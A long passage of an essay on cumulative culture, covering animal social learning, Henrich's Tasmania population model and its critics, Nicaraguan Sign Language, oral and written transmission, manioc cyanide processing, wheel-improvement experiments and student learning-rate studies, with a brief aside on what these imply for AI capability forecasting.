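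A whale's techniques last only while some living whale uses them, because a whale can't leave behind a tool, such as a net, for its calf to take apart and improve. Some dolphins in Western Australia do use a tool. They wear sponges on their beaks for protection while they search the sea floor, and calves learn this from their mothers, but the dolphins find the sponges rather than make them. Octopuses can open jars with their arms, but they have little chance to learn from one another, because most species live alone and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch.

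We can't tell from whales whether hands made the difference for humans, because whales lack hands and may also lack a language that can carry explanations. Nobody has shown that their calls can describe how to do something. It is hard to guess what hands or such a language alone would do for them.

### What bees and chimpanzees couldn't work out alone

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on the idea, once held by many researchers, that only humans learn from others what they couldn't have worked out for themselves.

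In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with sugar water inside. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Colonies left with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. To train demonstrator bees, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step. They then removed that reward and let untrained bees forage alongside the demonstrators. About a third of the untrained bees learned both steps.

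*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, describes an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a ball in it and push it shut. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned from them.

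These are better tests than Dean's box in one respect, because the experimenters first checked whether the animals could do the task without help. Failing for weeks or months still doesn't prove that no bee or chimpanzee could ever work it out alone. A bee might also learn by following the demonstrator to the blue tab and then fiddling with it, without copying the movement. The main gap is that humans invented the solution in both cases. Learners acquired a skill they hadn't managed to develop alone, but none added a third step for the next learner to copy, so the experiments didn't show knowledge accumulating.

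Performance can improve along a chain of learners without any special insight. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, Nicolas Claidière and colleagues showed baboons a grid with four squares lit up and had them touch those squares from memory. Whatever one baboon touched became the pattern for the next. Over the generations, the patterns turned into compact shapes that were easier to remember, and the baboons made fewer mistakes. This meets the looser definition of cumulative culture, but the baboons weren't solving harder problems, because their errors had made the task easier.

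Later work on wild chimpanzees gives Boesch's argument some indirect support. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, also in 2024, compared chimpanzee tool use across Africa with genetic evidence of past migration. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share the most complex techniques, which use several tools in sequence, but not more likely to share simple ones. That pattern makes sense if complex techniques are hard to reinvent and spread with migrating females. The finding is a correlation, though, and it doesn't show chimpanzees building on an earlier technique.

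So a bee, despite its tiny brain, can learn a skill it apparently couldn't invent. Intelligence may matter more for producing and recognizing improvements than for copying them.

### Henrich, Yudkowsky and the human lead

In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams credits accumulated culture with most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, arguing that no individual dropped in a jungle could design even a kayak from scratch. For the traditional view, Stewart-Williams quotes a 2006 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI: "The rise of human intelligence reshaped the Earth." On this view, humans built skyscrapers and landed on the moon because they think better than chimpanzees do.

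Henrich also attributes human success more to accumulated knowledge than to individual intelligence, and he uses stranded explorers as an example. He notes that young chimpanzees can match or beat people at some tasks, such as remembering where numbers appeared on a screen, though people who practise that task largely catch up. He still gives brains a role. In his account, useful knowledge gave an advantage to people who were better at learning it, so natural selection favoured brains suited to learning, and those brains could hold still more knowledge.

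Culture isn't enough without intelligence either. Viki, a chimpanzee, grew up in a psychologist's house and never learned to read. The human lead seems to depend on both culture and intelligence, as the area of a field depends on its length and width, so the stranded explorers don't show that intelligence contributes only a little.

Writers on AI forecasting care about this because the step from ape to human is their nearest precedent for a step from human to something more capable. Yudkowsky stresses how small the biological change was. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet the practical difference is enormous. If a modest improvement in thinking can make that much difference, an AI somewhat better than people might quickly become far more capable than they are.

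Forecasters who side with Henrich draw the opposite lesson. They think the big jump came from starting to accumulate knowledge at all, which can happen only once. They expect a slightly cleverer AI to join an economy that already accumulates knowledge and speed it up without outpacing it. Separately, Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change in what it selected for could bring a sudden large gain. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, which leaves fewer easy gains for a later system to make all at once.

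Henrich's account isn't necessarily reassuring, though, because if people got their lead from how well they pass on knowledge, AI systems could have an advantage even without being better thinkers. Loulis took five years to learn about fifty signs, whereas an engineer can copy a trained AI system, with everything it has learned, in minutes.

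## Tasmania and Nicaragua: the same brains with different means of passing knowledge on

Comparing people with apes can't isolate the effect of how knowledge is passed on, because their brains differ too. Two human cases come closer. People in Tasmania lived for about ten thousand years without outside contact, and deaf children in Nicaragua began to share a language that no adult had taught them. In both cases, researchers assume that everyone started with the same mental abilities, so differences in what people could do should come from how they learned from one another.

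### The tools missing from Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when dry land still joined it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were using only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears.

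Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost some of these skills because they were isolated. His clearest evidence is bone tools. A site called Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described Tasmanians refusing fish in disgust. Some of the missing bone tools were probably for sewing warm clothes. The Tasmanians Europeans met wore wallaby skins tied over the shoulder and greased their bare skin against the cold.

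Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer, so any explanation has to account for some skills declining while others improved. Some archaeologists suggested that fishing and sewing weren't worth the trouble in Tasmania's climate. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is further from the equator and has similar cold winds. People there hunted much the same kinds of animal, but with bows, nets and barbed spears, and they wore sewn capes and moccasins. They had also stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

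### Why the number of learners might matter

Suppose everyone in a new generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the last one. Most of their nets come out worse than hers, but a few come out better, through luck or experiment. If there are many learners, somebody will probably surpass her, and the next generation can copy that person instead. In a small group, even the best learner may fall short of her, and the standard drops a little each time this happens.

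To turn this into a formula, Henrich assumes that people's results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. On average, the best of N learners will then be β × ln N ahead of the group's mean, which is the gain from being able to choose whom to copy. Here β is the spread of the curve and ln is the natural logarithm.

The loss comes from copying badly. The most common result is worse than the expert's by an amount α. Because of the long upper tail, the average result is slightly better than the most common one, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

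change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. If α/β is 9, as it might be for something hard to learn, that takes about 4,550 learners. If α/β is 7, it takes about 616. Skill improves when there are more learners than the number required and declines when there are fewer.

N is smaller than the total population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children, counts only one sex because men and women had different crafts, and subtracts a fifth for older people who were unlikely to learn anything new. That leaves about 800. A skill with a ratio of 8 would slowly improve among 4,000 learners but decline among 800, while a skill with a ratio of 6 would improve in both groups. Isolation could therefore have caused the Tasmanians to lose their hardest skills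 without harming their stone tools.

A better way of passing on knowledge can make up for a smaller population. Reducing α/β from 9 to 7 has the same effect on whether a skill survives as multiplying the number of learners by about seven, so a good way of teaching net-making could help as much as adding thousands of people. But the teaching has to reduce α by a larger proportion than β. If lessons made everyone copy the expert in the same way, there would also be fewer lucky improvements, and if everyone copied perfectly, the skill would not improve at all.

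Like λ in Henrich's later formula, α combines the learners' ability with the quality of the channel. Henrich assumes that all human groups are equally able. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use his model to learn how much intelligence matters.

### Did Tasmanians really lose their hardest skills?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) write in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up. A bone point is made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. That is easier than weaving a basket or building a seaworthy bark canoe, which Tasmanians went on doing. They also passed on much of their knowledge through songs, dances and stories, many of which must have been harder to learn than sharpening a bone. If the model were right about Tasmania, the bone point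 should have been one of the last things Tasmanians gave up.

The evidence for fishing is uncertain too. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich points out that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and says that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. But if Tasmanians never fished, the disappearance of fish bones isn't evidence that they lost a skill.

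Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. They did say that a tool has to be considered along with everything people used it for, since sharpening a bone is easy but making a fitted winter coat with it isn't. The argument could still hold on that basis, but nobody has found the coats. Archaeologists infer the sewing from wear on similar tools elsewhere and from what mainland Australians did, so Tasmania is a weaker example than its fame suggests.

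The model itself has held up better. Vaesen and colleagues object that people don't all copy the single best expert, and that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference when people copied only their parents or only the most common behaviour. But Henrich had already worked out in 2004 that if people copy the best expert some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to keep it steady stays the same. Population size would then stop mattering only if nobody ever copied anyone but their parents. Among the Aka, a people of central African forests, most say they learned their skills from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters.

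Other critics suspected that the result came from the choice of a Gumbel curve, an objection that *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses. The effect is smaller with an ordinary bell curve, but still there. Henrich and colleagues also cite a study of women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's results followed a Gumbel curve, and the estimates of α and β suggested that the skill could decline if the teachers weren't good enough.

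Evidence from real populations is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on toolkits, and only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues reply that several of the negative studies use much the same data, and that a census doesn't measure how many people share ideas. A band of fifty that meets its neighbours every summer may be learning from thousands. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any negative result can be explained by saying the study counted the wrong people.

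Mark Collard, who co-wrote the critique, had himself found an effect among farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 such groups and found that larger ones had more tools, and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of food running out. But larger societies also tend to have specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who works iron occasionally. That extra practice could produce the same pattern without Henrich's mechanism.

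### Testing group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of counting the right people by deciding who can learn from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made properly. They then played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, where they could see how well the others had done and learn from them. Small groups were much more likely to give up on the net and go back to arrowheads for good.

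Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. The conclusions can differ partly because a group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include one good net-maker, even if nobody learns from anybody, so the best player's score can favour large groups when the average doesn't. In Henrich's model, a large group's only advantage is having one good person to copy, but the others still have to succeed in copying.

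Other experiments also disagree. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups accumulated more. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw a single design, and even then the improvement was about the same as for people working alone. Those who saw several designs had better planes to copy, but apparently couldn't keep track of them all. Having more people to learn from may help only when learners can pick out the right person and remember what she did.

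### A new language in Nicaragua

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Most lived with hearing relatives who knew no sign language, and communicated through gestures that each family had made up, which researchers call homesign. In 1974, a special school opened in Managua with 25 deaf pupils. It expanded from 1979, and according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, it had 251 by 1983.

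Teachers tried to teach the children Spanish, with little success. Among themselves, the children combined and regularised their gestures, and within a few years they had the beginnings of a new language. Younger children who arrived from the mid-1980s learned it from them and made it more systematic. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* (2015) compares how 18 signers from these two waves retold short silent videos. The later signers more often used positions in the space in front of them to show which character was acting. There is no reason to think that the later children were cleverer. Both waves had joined the school by the age of six, but the second wave met a richer language there.

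Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used this difference to test whether language affects how people reason about others' mistaken beliefs. In a typical story, a boy puts a toy away and leaves the room, and his brother moves it. The signers had to choose the picture that correctly finished the story, which showed the boy looking where he had left the toy. The task needed very little language. The later signers generally did well, but most of the first wave, who were adults by then, chose wrongly. The first wave also had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking.

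Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more of these signs, largely by spending time with younger ones at a deaf association, and then did better on the test. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because a difference between two age groups can't explain why the same people improved.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017) reports on homesigners, deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a shared language. They could work out what someone sitting opposite would see, but they failed tests of understanding mistaken beliefs, despite a lifetime of watching other people. Some hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling also failed, so unfamiliarity with such tests may explain part of the result.

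Pyers and her colleagues also tested reasoning about space. They hid an object in one corner of a small rectangular room with one wall a different colour, then blindfolded each signer and turned them around until they lost their bearings. Remembering something like "left of the coloured wall" helps in finding the object. The first wave, by then in their thirties, did worse than the later signers, who were in their twenties. People who marked left and right more consistently when signing were better at finding the object.

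Both studies were small, and a correlation between signing and searching doesn't prove that one causes the other. Studies of other deaf children have mostly had similar results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that those who learn language late are also late to understand mistaken beliefs, even on tests with hardly any words. A review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes one study in which sign language ability didn't predict how well deaf young adults did on harder tests of this kind. However, that study may have tested them in writing, which would have put some at a disadvantage.

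If language does have this effect, it helps people reason as well as carrying finished thoughts from one person to another. Learning signs for "think" and "know" may have given the older signers a way of reasoning they hadn't worked out in over twenty years of ordinary life. A better means of passing knowledge on would then also make people better at solving some problems, as inherited counting systems do.

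The older signers needed more language to understand mistaken beliefs, and they could still learn it as adults. Anyone who tested them only once might have concluded that they were incapable of understanding such beliefs.

### What writing adds

A skill that people pass on only in person can be lost when the few who have it die. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in far north-western Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make both again. The Greenland Inuit knew what kayaks were and badly needed them, and they were no less intelligent than their grandparents.

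Writing can preserve knowledge that nobody alive remembers, and objects people make can too, to some extent. The Tongan weaving technique died out after Europeans arrived, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. They could see how the threads lie by looking at the cloth, but a weaver can also write down which thread to start with and why.

Writing also helps people think, because they don't have to hold everything in their heads. Few of us can multiply 4,786 by 3,952 in our heads, but most of us can do it on paper with the same brain. And readers can go back to check whether an earlier line agrees with a later one, which is very hard to do with a long speech.

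People without writing can find it hard to tell whether they have repeated something exactly. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of epic poems in Yugoslavia. Some insisted that they sang a song word for word the same every time, but the recordings showed that the wording changed. They seem to have meant that they told the same story.

Oral tradition can still last a very long time. Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid collected Aboriginal stories from 21 places around the Australian coast that describe land now under the sea. The sea reached roughly its present level about 7,000 years ago, so they argue that the stories are at least that old. Tasmania may have an even older example. In the 1830s, colonists wrote down Aboriginal traditions about the sea covering the land bridge to the island. Duane Hamacher and colleagues argue that these traditions go back to the flooding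 itself, about 12,000 years ago. They also argue that a bright star in the traditions was Canopus, which was then much nearer the southern pole of the sky. If the traditions are that old, people who may have forgotten how to make bone points passed on a story for over 400 generations.

The historian David Henige doubts that anyone can show this. People who see a shallow strait or find shells inland can make up a flood story at any time, and researchers who search many stories for ancient events will find some that match by chance. The Australian stories are more convincing together than individually, because so many describe a coast that did move. The case for the star depends more on how one interprets a few lines in a colonist's notes.

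A story can survive even if every teller uses different words, but for some knowledge the exact words matter. Brahmin reciters in India have passed on the Rigveda, a collection of hymns over 3,000 years old, with remarkably little change. They learn the words in their normal order and in several other patterns. In one pattern, they recite the first three words as 1-2, 2-1, 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 1-2-3. Because they learn the same words in several ways, a mistake in one pattern is likely not to match another. The training takes years, and many reciters learn the sounds without learning what they mean.

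Writing makes such accuracy much easier to achieve, but it came late. The oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia, is a little over 5,000 years old, and most of it records goods such as grain and livestock. By then, people had already crossed open sea to Australia, domesticated wheat and built towns. Writing therefore helps explain why humans later accumulated so much more knowledge, but not why they began to accumulate it.

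Writing is also a poor substitute for a teacher in some ways. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that if you ask a written text a question, you only get the same words again. A beginner at stone knapping who learned little from speech alone would probably learn even less from a manual, which can't correct her grip.

Readers also need to know the language. Clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete have preserved a script called Linear A for over 3,400 years. Scholars can probably pronounce many of the words, because a later script they can read uses many of the same signs, but they don't understand most of the text.

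## Manioc and the rolling wheel: using knowledge nobody understands

People can pass on a technique without knowing why it works, just as Brahmin reciters can pass on a hymn without knowing what the words mean. Henrich's best-known example is manioc, also called cassava, a root that feeds much of the Amazon. Sweet varieties only need boiling, but bitter ones give off dangerous amounts of cyanide. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour, 2017) reports that most indigenous farmers in Amazonia prefer the more toxic kinds, despite the extra work of making them safe. The toxic plants produce more food. Wilson and Dufour compared yields in one Tukanoan settlement and thought the most likely reason was that insects and diseases harmed the toxic plants less (*Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, 2002).

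### Getting the cyanide out

An undamaged root contains very little free cyanide. It holds a compound called linamarin inside its cells and an enzyme, linamarase, in the cell walls. When an animal bites into the root, the two mix. The enzyme splits the linamarin into a sugar and acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. The Amazonian method sets off this reaction before anyone eats the root.

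The cook first peels the root and grates it to a wet pulp. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, grating matters most because it tears the cells open and lets the enzyme reach the linamarin.

She then washes and squeezes the pulp. The Denver Museum of Nature & Science's *Manioc press* describes a woven tube from Brazil that people stuff with wet pulp, hang from a tree, and pull and twist until the liquid runs out. Linamarin and acetone cyanohydrin both dissolve in water, so much of the poison leaves with the juice. The Tukanoans boil this juice before drinking it.

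In Henrich's account of the Tukanoan method, the solid part has to stand for two days before baking. During that time, the enzyme reaches more of the linamarin, and the acetone cyanohydrin has time to break down. Baking then drives off the hydrogen cyanide, which boils at about 26°C, but heat doesn't remove everything. *Konzo*, a review of the disease that badly processed manioc causes, notes that acetone cyanohydrin is much more stable in acid. In gari, a sour manioc meal, it disappears only slowly even at 100°C.

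The order of the stages also matters. Heat destroys the enzyme but not the linamarin, so dropping bitter roots straight into boiling water stops the reaction while much of the linamarin remains. Gut bacteria can later turn some of it into cyanide.

### Why skipping a stage looks safe

Henrich points out that boiling manioc removes much of its bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and stomach pains of acute poisoning, so a cook who only boiled the roots would think she had solved the problem.

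Smaller doses can do harm much later. Konzo is a disease that permanently paralyses the legs, usually within a week, in someone who had seemed healthy. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that 1 to 5% of people in affected areas have the disease, and sometimes as many as 20%. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes findings from the Democratic Republic of Congo that children in these areas have impaired cognition even if they don't have konzo.

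The body needs sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less harmful. A family that eats enough beans or fish may use a shortcut in preparing manioc for years without falling ill. In a drought, the plants produce more linamarin just as protein runs short. If someone then becomes paralysed, the family has little reason to blame a recipe it has used for years.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a stage paralysed one person in 200 each year. A household of six would have a 97% chance of getting through the first year without a case, and a 74% chance of getting through ten years. Most cooks who skipped the stage and watched their families carefully would conclude that it was a waste of time.

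A cook who copies her grandmother exactly avoids this mistake, and her grandmother needn't have understood the method either. If families with safer methods stay healthier and others copy them, a good method can spread without anyone working out why it is good. Nobody knows whether the Amazonian method developed this way. Its users do know that the raw root is poisonous and what the processing is for. But grating has to come before heating because of how the enzyme works, which they couldn't have known.

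Children seem ready to copy in this way. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. Some of the moves did nothing. When the box was transparent and this was easy to see, the chimpanzees tended to skip those moves, while the children mostly kept copying them. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, add that children even claim this is how things must be done. Skipping steps that seem useless worked better with the box, but it would be dangerous with manioc. Children who copy everything will also keep any useless steps their elders have picked up.

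### Manioc in Africa

Portuguese ships brought manioc to Africa from the sixteenth century onwards. Henrich argues that they didn't bring the Amazonian way of processing it, and that cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa as a result.

However, many Africans process manioc very well. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* estimates that soaking, fermenting and roasting the roots removes about 98% of the cyanide compounds. Konzo occurs in only a few areas, mostly during drought, famine or war, when people often cut the processing short.

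*Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes villagers who grew bitter manioc almost exclusively, because thieves often took the sweet kind, and who generally soaked the roots for two days. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* cites evidence that soaking for more than three days removes 90% of the poison. The villagers had no easy way to see how much safety they lost by soaking the roots for less time.

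### A wheel that gets faster

We can't watch the manioc method develop, so Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a technique could improve in the laboratory while people's understanding of it stayed the same. They used a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The weight on each spoke could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements.

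Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. Weights near the axle make it easier to spin, because a weight twice as far out adds four times as much resistance to turning. But moving the top and right-hand weights outwards makes the wheel lopsided in a way that helps it start, so the best arrangement is a compromise between the two.

French university students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and was paid partly for speed. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The first students' wheels averaged about 124 metres an hour on the last try, or 29 seconds for a metre. By the fifth student, the average was 146 metres an hour, or 25 seconds for a metre. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds.

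After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. Random guessing would give an average of 3.3 correct answers. The first students averaged 4.6 and the last 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently didn't improve even though the wheels did.

In another 14 chains, students could also write the next person a theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Understanding barely changed along these chains either, although the last students did slightly better if they had received a theory. Of the 56 students who received one, only six got a theory that covered both principles, while 32 got one that covered a single principle and 18 got one that was irrelevant.

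Students who inherited a partial theory tried a narrower range of wheels. Those who read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover that a lopsided wheel could be faster. Students did better on questions about the principle they had inherited and worse on questions about the other one. An explanation from someone who only partly understands can therefore leave a learner worse informed about what it omits.

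Derex's team didn't give anyone 25 tries alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the chains did better than one persistent person would have. Each student also had only about 20 minutes, which is little time to learn the physics. Experienced toolmakers have had much longer. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses research on the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, and reports that the hunters don't fully understand how their bows work.

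### Did the test miss what people understood?

Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, argue that researchers have focused on teaching and imitation and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical things work. They and their colleagues in Lyon also found a fault in Derex's test. "No difference" was never the right answer, but students who expected all three answers to be about equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. Those students would have scored at most about seven out of ten, however well they understood the wheel.

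The Lyon team built its own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that this time understanding improved along with speed.

The fault is real, but it probably doesn't explain Derex's whole result. The first and last students faced the same misleading option, and both groups averaged well below seven, so their scores could have risen. Derex's data are still consistent with a small improvement, of up to about one extra correct answer over the whole chain.

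Derex and colleagues reply that they never denied that people reason. From the start, their students tended to put the weights where they would help the wheel accelerate, rather than choosing arrangements at random. They claimed that a technique can improve without its users understanding it better. In Lyon, both the wheels and people's understanding improved, but this doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people may have learned something from the fast wheels they inherited.

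To find out why the first two teams disagreed, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues tested 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Scores on the wheel-comparison test had no clear relationship with wheel speed. But the theories people wrote became more accurate over the first four positions in the chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

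But someone who understood the wheel should be able to compare two wheels, since applying an idea to new cases is part of understanding it. A participant could also write an accurate theory by describing the fast wheel on the screen. Writing "Keep the weights near the axle" would earn marks even if the participant had no idea why it helped. The Gothenburg participants had learned what worked, but the evidence that they knew why is weaker.

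### Taking the physics away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex took a more direct approach in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology* by making understanding impossible for some people. In their first experiment, 450 people worked online in chains of five. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another moved four sliders that followed the same physics, but nobody told them about the wheel. For the third group, the computer randomly shuffled the rewards among the arrangements, so there was no pattern to find.

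Payments per try, which could reach 40 pence, rose in every group. The average gain from one person in the chain to the next was 1.2 pence with the wheel, 1.6 with the ordinary sliders and 1.3 with the shuffled ones. In the shuffled group, people could improve only by finding a good arrangement by luck and keeping it.

A pattern still helped a lot. People with the ordinary sliders earned about 11 pence more per try than those with the shuffled ones. Part of this lead was a head start, because beginners tend to set all the sliders equally, and with the ordinary sliders equal settings always make the wheel roll. In a second experiment with another 450 people, Saral and colleagues removed that advantage by making one weight heavier and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the end. The lead fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came from the first three people in each chain.

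Seeing a wheel made no detectable difference in either experiment. This counts against Osiurak's view that people rely on a special ability to reason about physical objects. Participants may just have noticed which sliders mattered.

The shuffled sliders show that improvement doesn't require understanding, at least in a simple case where a computer passes on every setting perfectly. They don't show that people could invent manioc processing by luck. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes between improving a technique that uses a known effect and finding a new effect to use, and expects the two to make different demands on the mind. All the wheel experiments test improvement. Somebody in the Amazon had to discover that a crushed root could become safe to eat before there was a technique to improve.

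### When the recipe stops working

Henrich's manioc cook gets the full benefit of a method she can't explain. O'Madagain and Tomasello discuss the same example and argue that people who copy without knowing the reasons struggle when circumstances change. A cook who knows only to soak the roots for three days can't tell whether two would be enough for a less bitter variety, or whether three are enough after a drought.

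Someone who knows the chemistry can adapt the method. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes how women in Mozambique learned an extra step for flour they had already made. A cook wets the flour, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for a few hours. The flour still contains the enzyme linamarase, so the water restarts the reaction and the hydrogen cyanide escapes into the air. The women took in less cyanide, and they could follow the instructions without knowing about the enzyme.

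They could also go wrong without knowing it. If a cook toasted her flour before wetting it, the heat could destroy the enzyme. Even if she followed every instruction correctly, she would then get little benefit, and the flour would look the same.

The researchers could catch such failures by measuring thiocyanate in people's urine, which showed whether they were still taking in cyanide. This test requires a laboratory, but not an understanding of the wetting method. The women had no laboratory, so they had to trust the researchers. A new recipe from someone who knows more, however good, lacks the track record of a grandmother's recipe, which has fed people for generations.

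## What people learn from abler people: practice, Ramanujan and Mochizuki

The women in Mozambique had to trust people who knew more chemistry than they did, but many of them could probably have learned that chemistry with a few years of schooling. Some other gaps between people look harder to close. Students learn very different amounts from the same lecture, and number theorists have spent over a decade on a colleague's proof without agreeing that it works.

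### How much students differ

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues analysed 1.3 million records of students practising online in maths, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. The Mathematical Association of America points out that students using these practice systems learn immediately whether they are right, get hints when they are wrong, and can try more problems of the same kind.

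The analysis breaks each course into small skills and estimates two numbers for each student. Leaving out the difficulty of the skill, the model is

log-odds of a right answer = starting knowledge + learning rate × earlier attempts

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 0 for a student who gets half the questions right and about 1.39 for one who gets 80% right.

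Students had usually attended a lecture or done a reading before they started practising, and they began at about 65% correct. The lower half began at around 55% and the upper half at around 75%, but both improved at very similar rates, about 0.1 log-odds per attempt, or roughly 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a student who starts at 75% needs about three attempts to reach 80%, and one who starts at 55% needs about twelve.

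Two later studies found similar results. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, report strong support in data from over 15,000 students, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells this kind of software. In a general chemistry course described in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, the middle half of the students started between 54% and 69%, and their learning curves then rose almost in parallel.

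Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the rates differ more than the word "astonishing" suggests. Even modest differences would matter over a whole course. If one student gained 0.08 per attempt and another 0.12, the first would need about fifteen attempts to get from 55% to 80%, and the second about ten.

Skycak's other objection is more serious. Suppose two students know no chemistry and hear the same lecture. Afterwards one gets 75% of the questions right and the other 55%. The first has learned more from the lecture, but the model counts the difference as starting knowledge. If both then improve at the same rate with practice, the model rates them as equally fast learners.

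Koedinger and colleagues suggest that people who seem quick may have had more good opportunities to learn beforehand. That is probably true of many students, but these data can't distinguish the effect of earlier learning from a talent for following lectures. The difference matters because someone trying to understand an abler person's idea often has only an explanation, with no graded exercises.

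The study's data come from people already enrolled in a course, practising skills that somebody had already divided into small pieces. Nobody has divided the hardest ideas in mathematics that way. The data therefore don't establish that "anyone can learn anything they want" with well-designed practice and some effort, a hope that The Hechinger Report says the study offers.

### Stretching a small memory

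An idea that nobody has broken into pieces puts more strain on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while thinking. Digit span, a simple test of short-term memory, measures the longest list of digits someone can repeat after hearing it once, which is about seven for most adults.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, 1980) describes how Faloon, an undergraduate with an ordinary memory, raised his digit span from 7 to 79. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for more than a year and a half. Someone read him random digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated them all correctly, and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

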